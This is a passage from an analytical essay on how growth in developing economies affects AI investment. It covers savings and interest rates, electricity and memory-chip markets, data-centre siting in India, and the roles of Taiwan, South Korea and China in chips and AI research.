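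Bernanke didn't mainly credit growth for the saving glut, which is a bigger difficulty for the idea that growth in poor countries supplies capital for AI. He gave most weight to financial crises, including those in Mexico in 1994 and East Asia in 1997–98. After them, governments built up reserves to protect themselves, and investment in much of East Asia stayed low. Thailand's current account went from a deficit of $14 billion to a surplus of $8 billion after a deep recession. A country can lend more abroad because it is investing less at home, so some of the glut came from weak growth.

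Much of the swing came from countries that are not much like Ethiopia or Nepal. China, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong account for 38% of it, and the last three are now rich. Some of the rest came from oil exporters. In *Global Imbalances*, Bernanke (2007) named "rapidly growing East Asian economies and oil-producing countries" as the main groups that had turned from borrowers into lenders.

Bernanke argued that during the technology boom of the late 1990s, foreign savings helped push up American share prices, which made it easier for companies to raise money. After the crash of 2000, he said, low interest rates mostly fed house building and house prices. A new glut of savings could therefore help AI companies if it came during a boom in their shares, but it might instead go mainly into mortgages. Bernanke didn't expect developing countries to go on lending for ever. They had younger workforces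 and less capital per worker, so in the long run they ought to borrow from rich countries.

### Who pays for AI in 2026

Profits are still the largest source of money for AI. The Dallas Fed noted in early 2026 that technology companies seemed to have funded much of the first $500 billion to $600 billion of investment from their own earnings. In an average quarter from late 2024 to mid-2026, the big companies that build data centres invested $196 billion, took in $198 billion from their operations and added $30 billion of net debt (EconoTimes, *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says*, 2026). They needed the debt partly because they were also paying shareholders.

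The ratings agency Moody's expects the capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and the data-centre company CoreWeave to total $800 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). Their cash flow after dividends was $644 billion in the year to June. If it stays at that level, they must find about a fifth of the money for 2026 elsewhere.

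Much of the difference comes from bonds. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Rijo (2026), in *AI's debt bill*, reports that Meta has sold bonds that mature in 2065 and Alphabet has sold a 100-year bond. Counts of AI debt that also include chipmakers and data-centre operators are higher. Goldman Sachs had tracked nearly $500 billion for 2026 by August, and Morgan Stanley forecast nearly $570 billion, according to dwealth.news' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt*.

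Companies also raise money by selling shares, and Meta was selling $35 billion of them in October, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). Some borrowing stays off their books because a separate company, which the technology firm only partly owns, borrows to build a data centre and repays the loan from the rent. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls this "shadow borrowing".

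The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". This opacity makes it hard to trace the money to particular countries. A pension fund in Canada may own a private credit fund that lends to a data centre in Texas, and savings from many countries pass through investment funds in Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands. Most of the money very likely comes from rich countries, because most profits, pensions and insurance savings are there.

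Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, are the most visible foreign source of capital for AI. The funds most active in AI belong to Gulf oil exporters. MGX, a state-backed investor in Abu Dhabi, helped to launch Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and Qatar's fund has bought shares in Anthropic. The World Bank classes the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as high income, so their investments don't show that savings in poor countries pay for AI. Growth in poor countries can contribute indirectly, because if India grows faster and imports more oil, Gulf governments have more to invest. But India then has less to save, and higher oil prices raise inflation and interest rates, as the Bank of England found in 2026.

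Savings that leave poor countries often go into central-bank reserves, which governments keep mainly in safe assets such as US Treasury bonds. This money can reach AI only indirectly. For example, when Bangladesh's central bank buys a Treasury bond, the seller may use the cash to buy a Microsoft bond.

### How much interest rates affect AI investment

Higher interest rates have done little to slow AI companies so far. Columbia's Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who wrote a long study of AI finance, said in September 2026 that high borrowing costs wouldn't "deter too much of that development" (Brown 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*). Meta, for example, raised most of the $30 billion cost of its Hyperion data centre from outside investors, at an interest rate at least one percentage point higher than it would probably have paid on its own bonds. This will add over $5 billion to the cost over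 the life of the deal. But the arrangement keeps the debt off Meta's books, so it doesn't show what Meta would do if all its borrowing became more expensive.

The economist Menzie Chinn expects interest rates to affect AI investment more from now on. In Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (2026), Chinn notes that American business investment kept rising in 2022 and 2023 while the Federal Reserve raised rates. Companies were then spending their own cash. They now depend on bond markets, so higher yields directly raise the cost of a new data centre. The prediction is plausible, but there is little evidence for it yet.

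AI equipment also loses value so quickly that interest is a modest part of its cost. The yearly cost of holding a dollar of capital is roughly

*c* = *r* + *δ*

where *r* is the return that lenders and shareholders require and *δ* is the share of its value that the asset loses each year. Suppose they require 10%, chips lose 20% of their value a year and buildings lose 4%. A dollar of chips then costs 30 cents a year and a dollar of buildings 14 cents. In Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, which puts the average near 25 cents. If *r* falls by 0.1 percentage points, the cost falls by about 0.4%.

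A fall of that size is plausible for a decade of faster growth in poor countries. Developing economies other than China produce roughly $20 trillion a year. If faster growth led them to lend the rest of the world an extra 0.5% of that, or $100 billion a year, after paying for their own investment, the extra lending would be about 0.3% of world saving, which is a little over $30 trillion a year. If a one-point fall in interest rates reduced saving and raised investment by a combined 3% of world saving, rates would fall by about 0.1 percentage points. Both assumptions are rough guesses, and the second could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

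On $305 billion of new bonds, the lower rate would save $305 million a year, which is what the six companies in Moody's forecast spend in a little over three hours. On Morgan Stanley's broader count of AI debt, it would save $570 million a year. Over the life of ten-year bonds, the $305 million a year would add up to about $3 billion. The formula gives a similar result. If investment rises by 1% for each 1% fall in its cost, a 0.4% fall would add about $3 billion to $800 billion of spending.

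Share prices might respond more strongly, because much of AI companies' value lies in profits they hope to make later. If investors require 14.9% a year instead of 15%, a dollar of profit ten years away is worth about 0.9% more today. That would make it slightly easier for OpenAI to raise money, but AI share prices often move by more than that in a day.

Actual investment would probably rise by less than 0.4%. Moody's expects shortages of chips and electricity to slow construction in 2027, and cheaper loans don't quickly increase the supply of either.

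Faster growth in poor countries could also compete with AI for capital. India and Brazil, the largest developing economies after China, usually run current account deficits, so they borrow more from the rest of the world than they lend to it. If faster growth raised their spending on power grids and railways by more than it raised their savings, interest rates might rise by 0.1 percentage points and AI investment might fall by up to 0.4%. The history of fast-growing countries is weak evidence that growth leads to more lending abroad, but much of that lending came from governments buying reserves after a crisis. Over the next decade, the effect on AI investment seems most likely to be close to zero.

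AI companies may well affect borrowers in poor countries more than the other way round. The Bank of England thinks AI's demand for capital may already be raising real interest rates around the world. By the same rough rule as in the example, $305 billion of extra borrowing would raise those rates by about 0.3 percentage points if none of it replaced other borrowing. The Kenyan government would also have to pay this increase if it borrowed to build a power station.

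## Does growth in poor countries make power and chips cheaper or dearer for AI?

Data centres need electricity, copper, transformers and chips, and people and businesses in growing countries buy most of the same things. A new factory in Vietnam needs a transformer, and someone in Ghana buying their first phone is also buying memory chips. How much these purchases raise AI companies' costs depends on how quickly producers can increase supply and whether AI companies buy in the same markets.

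When producers can't make much more, extra demand mostly raises the price. The rise is roughly

*p* = *d* / (*s* + *e*)

where *d* is the percentage more that people want to buy at the old price, *s* is the elasticity of supply, and *e* is the percentage by which buyers cut back when the price rises by 1%. A new copper mine often takes more than ten years to open. Suppose, then, that a 1% higher price brings out only 0.1% more copper within a year and leads buyers to use 0.4% less. If growing countries add 1% to world demand for copper, the price rises by 2%. Ten years later miners have had time to respond, and if *s* has reached 1.6, the price is only 0.5% higher than it would have been.

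Some products get cheaper as their market grows, because larger sales pay for bigger factories and manufacturers learn from making more. Solar panels have become about a fifth cheaper with each doubling of the total ever made, and batteries have become cheaper at a similar rate. At that rate, 1% more cumulative production lowers the cost by about 0.3%. Families in Pakistan who put panels on their roofs therefore make solar power slightly cheaper for everyone, including data centres.

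### Why demand in Lagos doesn't raise the price in Virginia

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world to use 33,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 28,200 in 2025. One terawatt-hour is about what 100,000 American homes use in a year. The table's figures for data centres worldwide come from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and the rest come from its *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. The rows overlap because each country's figure includes its own data centres.

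| Source of demand | Growth in yearly use, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|
| World | 5,400 TWh |
| China | about 2,600 TWh |
| Developing economies other than China | roughly 1,700 TWh |
| India alone | over 570 TWh |
| All the world's data centres | 465 TWh |
| United States | over 420 TWh |
| American data centres | about 210 TWh |

The 1,700 TWh figure is the 80% of growth that the IEA expects in emerging and developing economies, minus China's share. It is slightly too high because the IEA's group includes the Gulf states. Even so, developing economies other than China will add more than three times as much demand as all the world's data centres. But data-centre demand is accelerating. It grew by only 206 TWh in the previous five years, according to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA*.

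This is a less serious problem for AI companies than it would be if everyone bought power from one grid. No cable runs from Nigeria to the United States, and even India's five regional grids became one national network only in 2013. AI companies also put most of their computers in a few places. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity for 2024. The United States had 9.2 of these, including 1.9 in Texas and 1.8 in Virginia, and the paper projects that the American share will rise from 67% to 73% by 2030.

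The effect of faster growth is also much smaller than the totals in the table. The IEA expects India's electricity demand to grow by 6.4% a year, about as fast as its economy. If both grew by 7.4% instead, India would use about 100 TWh more in 2030, or half of what American data centres will add. Power stations in or near India would supply all of that extra electricity.

AI companies raise each other's power prices far more than growth in poor countries does. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI data centres alone could raise retail electricity prices by 8–9% by 2030 if grids and renewable power lag behind demand. Even that increase would hardly change whether a data centre is worth building, because electricity is a small part of its cost.

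### Fuel and equipment that everyone buys

Growing countries and AI companies do compete for fuel and equipment. Ships carry liquefied natural gas around the world, so a cargo that goes to Bangladesh can't go to Europe, and American exporters sell to both. Gas turbines, transformers and copper are also traded internationally. Share prices suggest that the pressure is greatest on equipment. The IEA finds that shares in makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment now follow AI much more closely, but that the AI boom has not raised the value of energy companies in general, because AI's demand is too small.

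We can work out how much price rises would matter from a financial model of a typical American AI data centre. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled a 100-megawatt site worth about $10 billion over its life and estimated how much of that value the owner would lose if various things went wrong.

| Change | Loss in value | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|
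| Opening is delayed by a year | $543 million | 5.4% |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 4.4% |
| Opening is delayed by three months | $178 million | 1.8% |
| Turbine price doubles | $168 million | 1.7% |
| Natural gas price doubles | $20 million | 0.2% |

The turbine and gas figures apply only to sites that make their own power while they wait for a grid connection. The model relies on public data and many debatable assumptions, but the differences are large enough that they would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

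Suppose growth in South Asia raised the American gas price by 10%. That would be a large effect, because most American gas never leaves North America. A site that generates its own power from gas would lose about $2 million of its $10 billion value. A site on the grid would lose more, because gas-fired power stations often set the price of electricity. If the price it paid for electricity rose 4%, it would lose about $18 million, or less than 0.2% of its value.

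When gas does become scarce, poor buyers cut back first. The energy crisis that followed the conflict in the Middle East in 2026 hit Bangladesh and Pakistan especially hard, because they import liquefied gas and can't easily pay more for it. Both used less electricity as a result, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. American electricity demand was still on course to grow by almost 2% that year, with data centres among the main causes.

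Turbines could matter more, because buyers have to wait for them. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, and factories can't keep up. Many American developers want their own turbines because grid connections take so long, and new transmission lines in rich countries can take four to eight years to build. The IEA calculates that a data centre running on its own power has to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it needs, since it has no grid to fall back on. The agency expects data centres to have between 15 and 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States.

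Faster growth in poor countries could lengthen the queue for gas turbines. If their power companies added 3% to world orders, a three-year wait would grow by about a month for every buyer, assuming manufacturers served customers strictly in order. Going by the loss from a three-month delay, each month of delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre roughly $60 million, far more than any likely rise in the price of gas would. But an AI company loses slightly less by paying double for a turbine than by waiting three more months, and a public utility in Nigeria can rarely afford to match that price. Much of the extra wait would therefore probably fall on the utility.

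Over a decade, the same orders from poor countries might help AI by encouraging manufacturers to expand. Turbine makers expanded for an American building boom around 2000, saw orders collapse soon afterwards, and have been wary of building factories since. Steady demand from Asia and Africa would make a new factory less dependent on demand from AI. Electrical transformers are a clearer case, because India makes and exports them. India's growing grid adds to the backlog of orders, but it also gives Indian manufacturers a reason to expand.

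Copper makes up too little of a data centre's cost for its price to matter much. If a 100-megawatt site contains 3,000 tonnes of copper at $12,000 a tonne, the copper costs $36 million. A 10% price rise would then add $3.6 million to the cost of a $10 billion project.

Growth in poor countries is most likely to make AI cheaper through batteries. An AI data centre's power use can swing by more than half within a second, and batteries smooth out these swings. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. Data centres are also starting to distribute power as high-voltage direct current, using techniques that engineers first developed for electric vehicles and renewable energy. Every electric scooter sold in Indonesia helps slightly to lower the cost of batteries and direct-current equipment, but Chinese buyers have so far lowered it much more.

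### What the memory shortage did to cheap phones

AI processors and phones both need large amounts of memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's memory chips, and they have moved much of their production to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of chips that sit beside an AI processor. The market-research firm IDC (2025) called this "a zero-sum game", because silicon that goes into memory for an Nvidia processor can't go into memory for a mid-range phone.

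By August 2026, memory cost phone makers over 300% more than a year earlier, according to *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). Companies that sold very cheap phones had almost no profit margin to absorb the increase. They shipped 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, but shipments of these phones fell by nearly 60% year on year in the second quarter of 2026. Popal and colleagues expected total phone shipments to emerging markets to fall by over 20% in 2026.

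IDC's December 2026 forecast goes further, predicting that shipments of phones under $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027 (Gangwar 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Supply agreements and AI orders already take up about half of memory capacity. IDC doesn't expect relief before the second half of 2028 and expects new capacity to go first to AI and other servers.

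IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall by about 353 million, but total shipments to fall by only about 314 million, from 1.27 billion to 953 million. This implies that sales above $200 will rise by about 40 million, probably in part because phones that used to cost $180 will cost $210. These forecasts are uncertain. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects shipments to fall by 6% in 2027, while IDC expects 12.6%, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). But both firms expect shipments of the cheapest phones to fall most. IDC expects shipments in 2027 to fall by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa and by 4.5% in Western Europe, where more people buy expensive phones or pay in instalments.

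AI companies can outbid phone makers for memory because it is a smaller share of what they buy and they earn more from it. Suppose a $150 phone contains $25 of memory and a $40,000 AI processor contains $3,000 of it. If the price of memory doubles, the phone costs 17% more to make and the processor 7.5% more. Someone in Kampala with $150 to spend can then no longer buy the phone. The owner of a 100-megawatt data centre, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate can earn nearly $200 million a month, will still pay the higher price.

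Even during the shortage, poor buyers can affect AI. If they had more money, they would bid for more memory and raise the price AI companies pay. Suppose people in developing economies buy 10% of the world's memory, and faster growth leads them to want 10% more. World demand rises by 1%, and with the same short-run elasticities as for copper, the price of memory rises by 2%. If AI companies cut their orders by only 0.1% for each 1% rise in price, they end up with 0.2% less memory. That would slow them down very little, and contracts that fix quantities in advance would make the effect even smaller.

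Over a longer period, the phone market has probably helped AI. IDC points out that phones and personal computers were for decades the main reason to make memory chips, so hundreds of millions of people buying cheap phones helped pay for the factories that AI companies now use. Phone buyers in poor countries could help pay for factories again if AI spending slows, because memory makers are more willing to build when they know they will have other customers. For now, though, AI orders are large enough to justify new factories on their own.

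The shortage also reduces AI companies' future sales in poor countries. Most people there who use ChatGPT or Gemini do so on a phone, so someone who can't afford a new phone may not use these services, let alone pay for them.

### How much of the world's AI compute is in developing economies?

AI companies could also benefit from growth in poor countries by building data centres there, though few have done so yet. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. All other countries, including Japan, Germany, France and the Gulf states, shared the remaining 10% or so.

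Other counts give similar results. The World Bank's *Compute* looked at the 500 most powerful supercomputers on a public list in June 2025. Middle-income countries other than China and India had 48% of the world's people but only 1% of the computing power on the list. Submission is voluntary and many companies don't take part, so the list is a poor measure of commercial AI. The World Bank also counted co-location data centres, where many customers rent space. Lower-middle-income countries had 5% of that capacity and low-income countries less than 0.1%, but most of these centres are used for ordinary computing rather than AI. Based on all the counts, developing economies other than China probably have 1% to 4% of the world's AI compute.

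Poor countries' share of AI computing capacity may not rise much. Xie and colleagues expect the ten largest national markets to hold 93% of AI data-centre capacity in 2030. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026), a study of where leading firms are likely to build, projects that over 90% of those firms' compute will be in North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific region. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe, including rich ones such as Japan, Australia and the Gulf states, will have about 11% of compute by the end of the decade.

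Reported spending on data centres in low- and middle-income countries rose from about $6 billion in 2015 to a peak of $31 billion in 2024, according to Aykut and colleagues. That peak was about an eighth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent on capital goods that year. Malaysia, India and Brazil have attracted the most foreign investment.

Poor countries have few AI computers at home. A firm in Nairobi can rent computers in Virginia over the internet, but poor countries rent few abroad. Lower-middle-income countries bought only 2% of American cloud computing exports in 2023, and low-income countries bought almost none.

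### Do data centres in India add to the total?

Companies plan to build much more data-centre capacity in India than it has now. Microsoft announced in December 2025 that it would invest $17.5 billion in data centres there by 2029. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to take 100 megawatts of capacity from the Tata group, with an option to expand to a gigawatt. The Indian conglomerate Reliance plans a one-gigawatt site at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Epoch AI lists the site for 2027 and expects it to hold the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit of computing power.

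These sites speed up AI only if they increase the number of working AI chips in the world. When chips are scarce, most of those installed in India would otherwise have gone somewhere else. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they choose where to put it. Microsoft plans to spend about $4.4 billion a year in India, which is less than 3% of its planned capital spending for 2026. If the Indian government had refused permission, Microsoft would probably have spent most of that money in another country.

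An Indian site adds to the total if chips can start running there sooner. In the United States a finished building may wait for a grid connection, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that delay costs more than any other problem they modelled. They rank India fifth of ten countries as a place to build, and estimate that it would be second if its projects opened a year earlier. Chips and servers cost about the same everywhere, so cheap Indian land and labour make little difference. Growth that came with a stronger grid and faster permits could therefore make India useful to AI companies, even if its electricity were no cheaper.

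Whether new sites in India add to the world's compute depends on whether memory or American grid power is scarcer. The IEA expects high-bandwidth memory to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. Until then, most new Indian sites will probably house compute that would otherwise have been installed elsewhere. If memory becomes plentiful before the American grid catches up with demand, a larger share of Indian capacity will add to the world total.

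Even then the addition would be small. The world had AI compute equal to 17.1 million H100s, and this had more than tripled each year since 2022, growing 3.3-fold annually, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). After another year at that pace, the total would be about 56 million, and the Jamnagar site would hold about 2% of it. If a quarter of the site's chips would otherwise have sat unused or never been made, the site would add about 0.5% to the world total.

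Little of that would go straight into frontier AI. Companies often build data centres in India to serve Indian customers quickly or to follow rules about where data must be stored, while a training run can take place almost anywhere. The leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI compute, so for now they can grow by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects that within a few years they will use so much of it that they can grow only as fast as total production. A new data centre in India would then matter more to them than it does today.

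Large data centres run day and night, and where the grid is weak they can cause power cuts or raise electricity bills for households and small firms. This may happen in India, and Aykut and colleagues warn that it could happen in any developing economy that attracts data centres faster than it builds power stations.

### Miners and data labellers

Growth also raises wages, including those of miners in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Peru who dig copper and other metals used in data centres. Higher wages may make these metals slightly more expensive. But a growing country also builds better roads, railways and power lines, which make mining cheaper, so it is unclear whether growth raises or lowers the price of the metals.

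Data labellers in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines sort images, rate chatbots' answers and write examples for models to learn from. If a laboratory spent $1 billion a year on such work, a fifth of it in developing economies, a 30% rise in wages there would add $60 million to its costs, which is less than 0.2% of what OpenAI spent in 2025. The laboratory could avoid part of the increase, because AI models now do some of the simpler labelling and much of the harder work goes to doctors, lawyers and programmers in rich countries.

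## Do Taiwan, South Korea and China show that development speeds up AI?

Poor countries' purchases, savings and demand for power all seem to affect AI only slightly today. Similar estimates for Taiwan and South Korea in 1960 would also have shown a small effect, and they would have been badly wrong. Income per person in each was about $160 that year, or roughly $1,700 in today's money, which is between the current levels in Nepal and Kenya. Taiwanese and South Korean companies now make most of the world's advanced chips and most of the memory that AI processors need. China was even poorer when it began its market reforms in 1978, and a Chinese company now publishes the best open-weight model (a model that anyone can download and run).

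Taiwan, South Korea and China are the best evidence that growth in poor countries can have a large effect on AI. A country that becomes a supplier or a rival could matter far more than one that only buys chatbots. Even a small chance that growth produces another country like Taiwan might therefore outweigh the effects of sales and savings.

### How Taiwan and South Korea got into chips

In 1973 Taiwan's government set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) to help the island's factories move beyond cheap labour. ITRI licensed chip-making methods from the American company RCA and trained engineers to use them. It then spun off two chipmakers, UMC and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC was a new kind of company, a foundry that makes only chips designed by other companies. South Korea's chip industry grew up inside large family-run groups. Samsung bought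 a small local firm, Korea Semiconductor, and Hyundai started the company that is now SK Hynix.

| Start of the business | Year | Income per person that year | In today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITRI, Taiwan | 1973 | about $700 | $5,000 |
| Samsung's chip business, South Korea | 1974 | about $560 | $3,700 |
| UMC, Taiwan | 1980 | about $2,400 | $9,400 |
| SK Hynix (as Hyundai Electronics), South Korea | 1983 | about $2,200 | $7,100 |
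| TSMC, Taiwan | 1987 | about $5,300 | $15,000 |

Neither economy was still among the poorest when it started making chips. By the World Bank's current income cutoffs, Taiwan was already upper-middle income when it set up ITRI and around the high-income cutoff when TSMC opened.

TSMC now makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips (Klingler-Vidra, *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, 2026). Taiwan as a whole has over 78% of the foundry market, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a book by the island's representative in Singapore. South Korea has a similar position in high-bandwidth memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of that market, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18% (Counterpoint Research, *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, 2026).

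Growth supplied savings and engineers that helped Taiwan and South Korea build chip industries, but it doesn't explain why they chose chips. Taiwan's government invested in TSMC when private investors were reluctant, and Samsung lost money on memory chips for years before making a profit. AI also contributes to growth. Taiwan's economy grew by nearly 9% in 2025, partly because of demand for AI chips, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026).

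### Would someone else have made the chips?

AI companies depend heavily on Taiwan now, but that doesn't show that Taiwan's development sped up AI. If TSMC's factories stopped tomorrow, AI companies would run short of processors within weeks, and nobody could replace the factories for years. But if Taiwan had stayed poor, other countries would have had fifty years to build the industry instead.

American, Japanese and European companies had the skills to make advanced chips. American companies invented the chip, and Japanese companies sold about half of the world's chips in the late 1980s. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. South Korean competition helped to drive Japanese firms out of the main kind of computer memory, so without Samsung more of them would probably have survived. Even now, TSMC isn't always first. Intel and Samsung both had products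 on the market in early 2026 that used the newest generation of chip technology, 2-nanometre, while TSMC's first was not due until the third quarter, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Making a first product is much easier than making millions, though, and TechInsights also describes a shortage of factories that can make the most advanced chips.

Chips from other countries would have cost more. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated that building a new chip factory and running it for ten years costs about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. The trade body was asking for subsidies at the time, so it had a reason to overstate the gap, but TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has put the gap at 50%.

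Manufacturing is a small part of what AI companies pay for a processor. If a processor sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to make, a 30% to 50% rise in manufacturing costs adds $3,000 to $5,000, or around a tenth of the price. Computing equipment is about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, so the data centre would cost 5% to 8% more. The world's AI compute has been more than tripling each year, so losing 8% of it would set growth back by less than a month.

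Slower technical progress would probably have mattered more. TSMC let small companies such as Nvidia design chips without owning a factory. Suppose that without Taiwan and South Korea, chip technology were now one generation, or two to three years, behind. If a generation gives about 40% more computing for the same money and power, AI companies could make up the loss with three or four months of growth at the present pace. But slower chips would also have held back the earlier research that persuaded investors to spend so much, so AI could have been delayed by up to two or three years.

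That range is a guess, but even its lower end is much larger than the effect poor countries are likely to have on AI through sales, savings or electricity. So the history of Taiwan and South Korea supports the claim that development can speed up AI.

### What China adds to AI research

China affects AI mainly through its own laboratories. The Beijing company Moonshot published its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in November 2026, and it leads the open-weight models compared in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measures how far back one has to go to find a closed model with the same score. A closed model is one that its developer keeps private and sells access to. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison using different tests.

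| Models compared with the best closed or American ones | How far behind |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release, 4 November 2026 (Raschka) | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months |

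Epoch AI also finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. A laboratory that stays a few months behind doesn't bring advanced AI closer just by repeating what the leaders have done, but it can help them by publishing methods that they copy. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when it explained how it had trained its R1 model to reason through problems. China produced 41% of the most important AI papers and 30 notable models, compared with America's 50, according to Caixin Global's summary of Stanford's AI Index, *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

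Some of this progress came from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own computers, staff and data from what they get from American technology. Among the American sources, they focus most on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, because it may contribute a lot and they think it can be curbed. To the extent that Chinese models depend on distillation, they follow American progress more than they add to it.

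Moonshot has also relied on American chips. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), which draws on press reports, states that Moonshot trained its earlier Kimi K3 model partly on Nvidia processors rented in data centres outside China. In November 2026 the American government began requiring licences for data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil that provide advanced chips to Chinese users. Moonshot then dropped a $150 million computing deal in Indonesia. Researchers at DeepSeek had estimated in October that the American lead could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible.

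China has plenty of electricity and buildings but not enough good chips. It has over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The gap in AI computing is far wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye studied one of China's largest AI sites for Epoch AI. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. The site has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, though it could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

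Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) project that Huawei's chips will provide about 1/25 as much total computing as Nvidia's, mostly because American export controls keep the best manufacturing equipment out of China. China's growth has paid for a large AI industry, but for now China can't buy the chipmaking equipment that industry needs most.

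China may have done more for frontier AI by educating researchers. MacroPolo, an American research group, studied researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 47% of those it ranked in the top fifth of the field had taken their first degree in China. Many had since moved to the United States, where they slightly outnumbered researchers with American first degrees. Economic growth helped pay for the huge expansion of Chinese universities after 1999, so this is a fairly direct link from development to American AI research.

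### Does rivalry with China make American companies move faster?

A Chinese laboratory could speed up the American ones without ever overtaking them, by alarming them or their government. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, recalls that DeepSeek's success wiped $1 trillion off the value of American technology shares in early 2025. Gul counts three leading American laboratories and dozens of capable Chinese ones, any of which might produce the next surprise.

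It is harder to show that Chinese competition made American companies invest more. OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate programme on 21 January 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 only the day before, and the fall in share prices came six days after the announcement, so the companies must have planned Stargate without reacting to either event. American laboratories also compete with each other. Google rushed to respond to ChatGPT in late 2022, when no Chinese company had anything similar. If China had no AI industry, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still have strong reasons to hurry.

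Rivalry probably has more effect on the government. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and used competition with China to argue for lighter regulation and faster permits for data centres. A year later, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that Chinese advances were putting more pressure on American companies and policymakers.

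China could also prevent a slowdown in American AI development. tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to slow down together so that safety research has more time. They think the key question is whether Chinese laboratories would catch up in the meantime. Politicians are less likely to allow a slowdown if they believe those laboratories would catch up, even if Chinese AI has never led American companies to spend more.

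Cheap Chinese models might instead reduce investment. If businesses can do most of their work with models they control, American laboratories may struggle to justify their prices and spending, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). When a free model catches up after three months, a laboratory can charge a high price for each advance for only about that long. That could encourage it to release models more quickly, but it also makes each one less profitable. American investment has kept rising so far, which suggests that the lost profit hasn't been large enough to discourage it.

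On balance, rivalry with China has probably brought advanced AI somewhat closer, mostly through its effect on American politics. But China is a poor guide to what growth elsewhere would do. American politicians worry about China because it is a military rival with 1.4 billion people and a strong AI industry. Faster growth in Tanzania or Peru wouldn't cause the same alarm.

### How often does growth lead to a part in AI?

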